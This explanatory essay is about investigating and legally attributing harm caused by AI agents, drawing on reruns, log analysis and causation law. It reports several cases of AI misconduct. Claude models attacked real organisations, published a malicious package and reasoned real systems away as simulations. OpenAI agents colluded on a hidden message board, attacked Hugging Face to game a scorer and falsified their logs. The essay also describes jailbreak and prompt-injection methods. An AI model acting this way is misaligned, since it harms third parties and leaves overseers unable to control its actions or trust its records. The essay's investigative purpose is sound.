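Larger commercial models look much steadier than Larsen's small ones, at least in conversation. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions with high stakes or clear right answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times. Individual models took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of the questions. On average, the answers to a question were spread over the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions, compared with about 2.4 for the model trained on insecure code.

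Graham and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous questions, which partly explains the contrast with Larsen, whose least stable requests were the ambiguous ones.

Agents are less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks, such as web research, and on airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

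Average consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The score is strict, since a single failure in five runs lowers it by almost two-thirds, but that seems reasonable for a system that issues refunds. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. In some tasks the order matters, as when an agent deletes files before backing them up.

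### Consistent error and random variation

A model with a 5% failure rate might fail every time on one request in 20, or fail in one run out of 20 on every request. A single test of the right request would expose the first kind of failure, but the second may not recur when someone tries to reproduce it.

Studies do not always distinguish random failures from consistent ones. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt 100 times and found an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater treats the failures at temperature zero as evidence of random behaviour, but an average across prompts cannot show that, because some prompts may fail every time.

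Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. The researchers calculated what share of the total error came from variance, using at least 30 answers per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety scenarios. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In some settings, the share was also higher for larger models. The researchers expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

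Graham and colleagues dispute the result about size, and they seem to be right. They used the original study's code to score invented answers. A model that was correct eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum for incoherence, while a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. The score can rise simply because a better model has little consistent error left. When they measured the original data in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, the largest models were more consistent than the smallest.

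The flaw in the score is less likely to explain the finding about length. It makes more accurate models look more random, but models were less accurate on the questions that took them longest. Longer attempts also varied more than shorter attempts at the same question, with similar accuracy. It therefore seems reasonable to expect more random failures from an agent on a long task than from a chatbot giving a short answer.

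Hägele and colleagues also showed that averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error but leaves the consistent part unchanged. Averaging is useful for a question with a known set of answers, but not when an agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as deleting files.

A random failure may not recur in a single rerun, even if the model caused it. Investigators therefore rerun the model many times from a point in the record, as Anthropic has done for real incidents.

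### A rare act over many uses

Suppose that each use of a model has a probability p of a harmful act, and that the uses are independent. The chance that one use is harmless is 1 − p. The chance that n uses are all harmless is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of a harmful act in each use is 1 in 100,000, the chance of no harmful acts in a million uses is (0.99999)^1,000,000, or about 0.000045. The chance of at least one is therefore about 99.995%, and the expected number is ten.

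| Number of uses, at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

**A single harmful act can be unpredictable even when the rate of such acts is known.** If a model causes harm in 1 of every 100,000 uses, it is sensible to predict that any particular use will be harmless, but a company that expects a million uses can be almost certain that some will cause harm. Someone who defends a model's conduct as unpredictable may therefore be right about the act but wrong about the rate, and legal foreseeability depends heavily on which of the two a court considers. The distinction also helps a person who used the system only once, because they took just a 1 in 100,000 risk.

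The formula works with an average rate if each use is a fresh draw from the same mix of requests, but not if one particular request is repeated, because that request has its own rate. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) tested agents against simulated attacks that developed over many turns, and ran each combination of scenario and attack repeatedly. GPT-5.6 Sol did something unsafe in 3% of the combinations on a single run, and in 11% at least once in ten runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 5% and 18%. If every combination had carried the same independent 3% risk, Sol would have done something unsafe at least once in ten runs in about 26% of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The observed 11% suggests that the failures cluster in certain combinations, which a developer can look for and try to fix.

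Before releasing a model, a company may be able to estimate how often the model will give bad replies. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had the new model write a replacement and counted the bad ones. They studied about 1.3 million conversations across several releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a fault called calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases and later found in 35.2.

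In a million cases, this is the difference between 17 and 352 occurrences. Either number makes at least one practically certain, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 21 can still establish that a harm will happen, but it is a poor guide to how much harm to prepare for. Overall, assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well as forecasting, mostly because many of the rates hardly changed.

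OpenAI was also forecasting the behaviour of its own product, with its own model as the judge and many past conversations to draw on. The method gave weaker but still useful forecasts with public chat data, so an outsider can attempt it. A developer that releases a model's files and never sees how people use them finds it much harder to estimate the rate.

### How many runs a reliable rate needs

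The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to find out. A few are often enough to learn what a model usually does with a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run matched the majority label from all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three runs matched it 95.1% of the time and ten runs 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs. Temperature also makes a large difference. A single run matched the result of five runs at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

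Measuring rare behaviour takes far more runs. If a model does nothing wrong in n runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. By the formula for repeated use, a model with that failure rate would produce n clean runs only about 5% of the time. Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. To show that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs.

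Estimating the failure rate takes even more runs, because the tester has to observe many failures. The typical relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so 100 failures give an error of about 10%. If the model fails once in 100,000 runs, observing 100 failures would take about ten million runs. The runs must also resemble real use, or the estimate won't reflect how often the model fails in practice.

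Running each prompt once can still give an accurate average over a large set of prompts, because chance variation largely cancels out, but it is a much less reliable measure of how a model responds to any one prompt. If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in 20, a single test will pass it 95% of the time, and a tester who happens to see the failure may conclude that the model always complies. Broadwater found that models with similar results at three or fewer runs per prompt could have quite different failure rates when each prompt was run more times.

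Attribution usually concerns one request and one act. If an investigator runs the agent that deleted the client's records another 20 times and it never deletes them again, the deletion may have been a one-in-a-million accident or something the agent does one time in ten.

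## Reconstructing an incident from logs and reruns

Running the agent again can show how often it deletes a client's records, but not why it deleted them on that occasion. For that, an investigator also needs the log, which contains the agent's instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and the results it got back. A language model continues from whatever text it receives, so an investigator can cut the log at any point and run the model from there, with the remaining text unchanged or slightly edited. Researchers call this resampling.

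A full reconstruction has six steps:

1. Preserve the exact model version, its instructions and settings, and all the records.
2. Read the model's stated reasoning alongside what it did.
3. Cut the log at chosen points and question the model there.
4. Rerun the model from those points without changing anything.
5. Change one piece of evidence and rerun it.
6. Compare the results with each other and with those of other models.

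In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that used these methods on incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests.

### Four tests that reached real systems

In each test, the model had to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The companies in the scenarios were fictional, and Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking by its released models, which is standard when testing what a model can do.

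- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. This happened in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.
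- An unreleased research model lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the machine and broke into another organisation's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also broke into a third party's machine.

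People made several mistakes in setting up and monitoring the tests. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs during the tests. Anthropic also had not told the models which systems were off limits. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which makes the misconfiguration a factual cause of all four. The models' behaviour may also be a factual cause, which reruns can test.

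### Preserving the model and the records

To rerun an incident, the investigator needs the same weights, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and permissions, not just a product with the same name. Anthropic could rerun its models because it still had them, including the unreleased one.

Finding the records can be difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed the fourth because the search left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them but found nothing else as serious. Records of runs in which nothing went wrong are also worth keeping, since investigators need them to work out how often the harmful act occurs.

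Long runs are also harder to reconstruct, and each of these lasted between 10 and 34 hours. When a log grows too long for the model to process, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The model then works from the summary, so an investigator who has only the full log doesn't know exactly what input the model had when it acted.

### Reading the reasoning and the actions

The log of a modern agent usually includes its chain of thought, the text it generates while working out what to do next. Anthropic's investigators relied mainly on this text and the record of actions. These records show what happened and in what order, and often suggest why.

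Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026. It took hundreds more actions trying to get an account on PyPI, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When real security scanners installed the package, it described them in its reasoning as part of the exercise.

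A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model, so this reasoning does not establish that the model made an honest mistake. Anthropic therefore tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the system was real. It showed separate instances of the model each result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the results as signs of a real system for about 1% of its actions (three cases). It described the results as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address the question for 27%.

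Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence in isolation, but something in the context of the run led it to a different reading. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the separate instances were answering a direct question and saw each result without the earlier text, which included Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may come from that false statement rather than from a tendency to excuse harmful acts.

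Anthropic also tried to look beyond the model's written reasoning, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 234 actions, the written reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, and for 44 of them the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as weak support for what the other methods found.

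### Questioning the model

To question a model, the investigator cuts the log off at a chosen point, adds a message such as "Could your actions affect real systems?" and collects many answers. This can bring out considerations the model did not mention while working. Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers just after it committed to publishing the package, but in almost none by the time it published it. The rate rose back to about 40% after the software replaced part of the log with a summary for the second time, which suggests that the accumulated text of the run had been affecting the answers.

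The answers also depend on how the investigator asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked an ordinary follow-up question and 27% of the time when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%.

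Opus 4.7 changed its answer more readily. When asked whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. The model then answered every time that it had no permission. Because the follow-up questions were leading, these answers show that Opus 4.7 could work out the right answer with help, but not that it had known the answer during the attack. The model also generates each reply by reading the log, not by remembering the attack, so its explanation may be no better than a stranger's explanation of the same log.

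### Rerunning without changes

Rerunning a model from the same point with nothing changed tests whether its action was typical for that situation or a fluke. The research model had eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped, which Anthropic cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its original decision to stop was probably luck.

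The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But the decisions may be strongly correlated, in which case a model that continues once may keep continuing. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

The research model's mistake, by contrast, was repeatable. Earlier in the run, the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic reran that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

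A rerun that starts late in a log keeps all the earlier steps, so it can show what the model tends to do once it is halfway into an attack, but not how likely it was to get there. Estimating that likelihood takes many complete runs from the beginning, and a separate incident provides some. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. That appears to leave one such run among the 79 with other models. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the rate does not carry over directly to Anthropic's tests, but it is evidence that the PyPI incident was not a freak event.

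### Changing one piece of evidence

If changing one detail in the log changes the model's behaviour, that detail probably mattered. Anthropic used such edits to test the most obvious excuse for Mythos 5, that it attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulations.

The researchers reran the model from the point just before it committed to its plan, adding hints that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. A mistaken belief that the systems weren't real therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

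Mythos 5's uncertainty about whether the host was live partly explains its behavior. When Anthropic added a line stating clearly that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route to publishing the package. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The model apparently needed something close to proof before it would stop, whereas we would expect a careful person to stop and check at the first serious doubt.

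Anthropic also inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the log, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, where the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it.

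This complicates one of the company's suggestions from July, that the incidents might not have happened if the prompt had clearly stated what was in scope. The run had 1,881 actions, and if a reminder loses more than half its effect in three turns, a reminder at the start might have had little effect by the end. But it might still have kept the model from starting the attack, and reruns that begin mid-attack can't rule that out.

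Edits to the other two logs suggest different causes.

| Model | Change to the log | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's system in about 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | About 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
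| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Research model | Company name or other details made to look fake | 0% |
| Research model | Neutral sentence added to its reasoning | 14% |
| Research model | Sentence added to its reasoning stating that the target was real | 100% |

Opus 4.7 already described the company as real, so further proof of that made no difference, but evidence about permission did. This fits the model's stated assumption that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. The issue of permission came up in only 1.5% of unchanged reruns.

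The neutral sentence, included as a control, contained no evidence either way, yet the research model backed off more than twice as often with it as without it. Any insertion may change a model's behavior, so an investigator should compare an informative edit with an uninformative one as well as with the original log. Edited logs can also look unnatural, and in Anthropic's longer reruns another Claude model had to make up the computers' responses. Other models also did most of the scoring. For this reason, Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

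Anthropic also changed the research model's instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every rerun, the model then gave up within four turns of its target shutting down. Whoever left out a working exit therefore contributed to the outcome. The same is probably true in the case of the early Opus 4.6, which had tried to leave, though Anthropic has not studied that incident in the same depth.

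### Comparing other models and other training

Rerunning the same log with other models shows whether most models would have done the same thing in that situation. In a one-step test at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Most of the other Claude models held back in more than half of reruns, and Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did so every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back on the research model's log, so it isn't simply a more cautious model.

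These models were continuing an attack that another model had started, which is an unusual basis for judging them. Anthropic therefore also built a simulation of the scenario and ran it from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The simulation software was designed to provoke bad behaviour, which probably inflates all three figures. The models were also correct when they called this environment a simulation.

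Only a developer can compare different ways of training the same model. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. The company released the other version, which its employees found much more usable. At the time, Anthropic's safety tests had shown only a small difference between the two, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

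After the incidents, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished training it with a wider set of these exercises. This copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour, though it has not found a single root cause. An outside investigator with only the log and the finished model could not have discovered the likely role of the missing exercises.

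### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as simulated. The newest model had also stopped once it recognised that a target was real.

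Anthropic withdrew this reading in its September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. In the reruns, Mythos 5 had often gone ahead even when it wrote that its target might be real, and the research model had rarely stopped. Anthropic now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or had tried to hide what they did.

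In its September account, Anthropic still includes the operational failures and calls the configuration error the proximate cause, but it adds a second cause and takes it more seriously. In both accounts, the company is judging its own product. The July version was more comfortable for a developer. In the September version, Anthropic admits something about training that it could have kept to itself, which is some reason to trust that account. Anthropic also reports that its newer models behave better, and an outside check would be more valuable for that claim.

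Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate. It relied entirely on Anthropic's own August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

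### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during another set of security tests. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

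OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and most of the rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

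The apparent motive was to get a passing score. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers but assumed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

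OpenAI's instructions clearly allowed only one specified method, and the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. It is therefore harder to attribute their actions to confusion than those of the Claude models. However, many agents were also acting on requests from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances. With so many agents involved, a single agent's log may not explain its actions, and the investigators had to trace which agents had written and read the messages.

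The investigators could do little beyond the first two steps of the procedure. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and barred even its own researchers from accessing it, so the investigators could not query or rerun it to test whether the agents would have attacked if their tasks had been possible, or if the agents had never found the message board. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board.

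OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13, although by its own account agents had been using such boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

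Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary of a plainly malicious act did not make clear that the act was deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

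In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents also deliberately falsified the log. Their stated aim was to mislead the automatic scorer, not human readers. The falsifications that the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign of anything more ambitious but could not rule it out. Logs are weaker evidence when an agent could alter them, so investigators should check such logs against records kept elsewhere, including the victim's.

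## Separating the attacker's part from the model's part

An investigator can use logs and reruns to find out what a model did and how often it would do it again. If someone intended the harm, the investigator also has to work out how much of it came from that person and how much from the model.

### Five situations

An attacker's relation to the model can take several forms, and sometimes there is no attacker:

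1. A user intends harm, asks the model for it and gets it, as Grok's users did when they asked it to undress photographs.
2. A user intends harm and gets it by jailbreaking the model.
3. An outsider manipulates an innocent user's model through prompt injection.
4. An attacker sets a model to work, but the model goes beyond what the attacker wanted or does something else.
5. There is no attacker, and the model does harm in the course of an assigned task.

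When a user asks for harm and gets it, the model's part depends on what the user could have done without it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed the abuse reports that AI companies publish and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work, such as writing phishing messages, and rarely for novel attacks. This suggests that the model's part is often small. But the paper also points out that cheap models let people without the usual training attempt attacks, and those people may not have been able to do so without a model.

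If the user used a trick to get past the model's safeguards, an investigator can rerun the request repeatedly without it. If the model then refuses every time, the trick mattered, and the developer can show that it had safeguards against the request. How strong those safeguards were depends on how much effort the trick took.

When the attacker is an outsider, the comparison is between runs with the planted instructions and runs without them. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website containing hidden instructions for any agent that scans it to attack a different website.

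When a model departs from an attacker's wishes, the investigator has to compare the attacker's instructions with the model's actions. Suppose a thief tells an agent to copy a company's database, and the agent also deletes the original. The thief can reasonably be blamed for the deletion, but the developer can't claim that the agent did only what it was told.

When there is no attacker, as in the security tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, investigators can only compare models, instructions and permissions. A single incident can also involve more than one of these situations.

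### An espionage campaign run largely through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which people bypassed a model's safeguards and the model then worked unreliably for them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

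Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also built software that split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, which hid the wider purpose from Claude.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. People chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take.

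The 80% to 90% figure measures effort, so it should not be treated as the model's share of the responsibility. The operators made the main decisions to do harm in their few minutes of work, and without those decisions there would have been no campaign. Happe and colleagues note that requiring human approval helps well-meaning operators avoid accidents but does not stop malicious ones, who can approve the attack. In this case, the approvals are mainly evidence of the operators' responsibility.

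It is harder to say how much Claude added. The group relied mostly on standard, publicly available hacking tools, and because it was state-sponsored, it may well have had people skilled enough to use them without Claude. It might have attacked some of the same targets anyway, though probably not so many at once. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and its report includes no reruns of the attack, so the evidence doesn't show what would have happened with another company's model or with no model.

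Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had not asked for these errors, which probably reduced the harm because the operators had to check everything. An error that nobody requested could just as easily increase the harm, for example by damaging a system that the operators only wanted to read. They would still have chosen to use an unreliable agent against other people's computers, but the developer could not attribute the error itself to their instructions.

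### Why randomness strains the but-for test

The usual test of factual cause is the but-for test. In an American civil case, the claimant must show that the harm, more likely than not, would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft of an influential summary of American law, notes that this is usually easy to show for a traumatic injury. If a passenger breaks a leg in a serious collision, everyday experience is enough to identify the cause.

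Everyday experience helps less when an agent behaves randomly. If an agent deletes records in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that it will delete nothing when rerun once without an irrelevant comma, which would make the comma look like a but-for cause. As with reworded questions, we can tell whether the change mattered only by comparing rates over many runs.

Rates can also mislead when a second cause would produce the same harm if the first were removed. Suppose two agents receive the same instruction to delete a file, and the first deletes it. If an investigator reruns the incident without the first agent, the second deletes the file instead. Removing only the second changes nothing either, so neither agent seems to matter. In *HANSARD*, a proposed system for investigating groups of agents, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) call the deliberate use of this effect "attribution laundering".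 They propose holding the other agents to what they actually did, so that none can step in, and also measuring the effect of removing all the agents together. They would report a failure to find a cause as a limit of the search, not as proof of innocence.

### The probability of causation

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem with disease. Smoking greatly increases the risk of lung cancer, but some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do, so a doctor often cannot say what caused a particular patient's cancer. The usual answer is to compare rates:

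probability of causation = (rate with the factor − rate without it) ÷ rate with it.

The Supreme Court of Texas, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza* (2011), repeated an example from one of its earlier cases. A condition occurs in 6 of every 1,000 people who do not take a certain drug. If it occurs in 9 of every 1,000 who do, about 6 of those 9 would have had it anyway and the other 3 are extra. Nobody can tell which 3, so the probability that the drug caused the condition in any one of the 9 is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. At 12 in 1,000 the probability is 50%, and above 12 the drug is more likely than not to be the cause.

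The formula assumes, among other things, that the difference in rates comes from the factor itself. This assumption can fail in a study of patients, because people who take a drug may already be sicker than those who do not. It is much safer with reruns, because the investigator can change one thing and leave the rest of the log the same.

The individual case must also resemble the cases in the study. For a model, this means the same version, settings and log. Any other factor that interacts with the one under study must be present to the same degree. If planted text affects a new model much more than an old one, the rate measured with the old model doesn't apply to the new one.

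Finally, the formula assumes that the factor only adds cases. If a drug causes a disease in some people and prevents it in others, the two effects partly cancel, and the difference in rates understates how many people the drug made ill. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* therefore describes it as a common fallacy to equate the fraction calculated from rates with the probability of causation. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean case about smoking and lung cancer, treats the result as a lower bound on the probability. A factor may also bring forward a harm that would have happened later, so an investigator who stops each rerun after a few steps could mistake an earlier deletion for an additional one.

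### The doubled-risk rule

The probability of causation exceeds 50% exactly when the factor more than doubles the rate. Some American courts have required this increase in toxic-exposure cases, where claimants say a drug or chemical made them ill.

The Ninth Circuit (1995), a federal appeals court, applied the rule under California law in a case about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two children had been born with limb defects, which occur in about one in 1,000 births anyway. The court held that their statistical evidence had to show a rate of more than two in 1,000 among children whose mothers took the drug. None of their experts on disease statistics claimed the rate was that high, and the children lost.

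Texas is stricter. Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old man with a long history of heart disease, died of a probable heart attack after taking the painkiller Vioxx for 25 days. A jury awarded his family damages, but the Supreme Court of Texas overturned the verdict. The court required at least two sound studies showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk in patients similar to Garza, and evidence excluding other plausible causes with reasonable certainty. The family's evidence came from controlled clinical trials, which the court agreed are more reliable than observational studies, but it still required a doubling. The ruling matters for reruns of the model because they resemble a controlled trial more than a survey of patients.

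Other courts treat a doubling of risk as one piece of evidence among several, and the American Law Institute considers a fixed threshold usually inappropriate. A smaller increase may be enough if the claimant can rule out other known causes, while a larger one may not be enough if the claimant differs from the people in the study. With AI, the log can often provide more evidence about the particular case. If the planted text listed an unusual set of files and the agent deleted exactly those, the text is more likely to have caused the deletion than the overall deletion rate would suggest.

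A strict rule also has an odd effect on products with many users. If an update to a model raises the rate of some harm by 90%, the update is responsible for about 47% of the harms, which could be hundreds of cases, yet no victim can prove causation from the rates alone. If it raises the rate by 110%, every victim can, including the roughly 48% who would have suffered the same harm anyway.

No court appears to have applied the doubled-risk rule to an AI model yet. If one does, the source of the reruns will likely matter. The Ninth Circuit gave more weight to research that experts had done independently of a lawsuit, and reruns of an incident are almost always done afterwards, often by a company with a stake in the result. But the court made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, which exist largely to serve the law. Forensic reruns might also qualify if their methods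 become established.

### The deleted-records case

In an invented case, a company uses an AI agent to handle customer email, with permission to change and delete customer records. One email contains planted instructions to delete the records, and the agent follows them. The agent's supplier had recently replaced the model inside it with a new version from the same developer.

An investigator reruns the log on the old model and the new model, 200 times each with the planted text and 200 times each without it.

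| Model | Deletions with the text | Deletions without the text |
|---|---|---|
| New | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Old | 10 of 200 (5%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |

With the new version, the attack accounts for (30 − 3) ÷ 30, or 90%, of the deletions. With the planted text present, the new version accounts for (30 − 5) ÷ 30, or 83%. Allowing for chance in samples of this size, the ranges are roughly 77% to 96% for the attack and 68% to 91% for the new version. The attack made a deletion ten times as likely and the new version made it six times as likely, so both would easily meet a doubled-risk rule.

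The two shares add up to 173% because they overlap. One is the share of deletions that would not have happened without the text, and the other is the share that would not have happened with the old model. Many of the deletions required both the text and the new model, so both shares count them in full.

The American Law Institute gives a similar example from disease, in which a worker's exposure to asbestos multiplies his risk of lung cancer by 5 and his smoking multiplies it by 12. Together, they multiply it by 60. Without the asbestos, his risk would fall by 80%, from 60 times the baseline to 12 times. Without the smoking, it would fall by 92%, from 60 times to 5 times. A jury may find that both were causes of his cancer.

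### Making the shares add up

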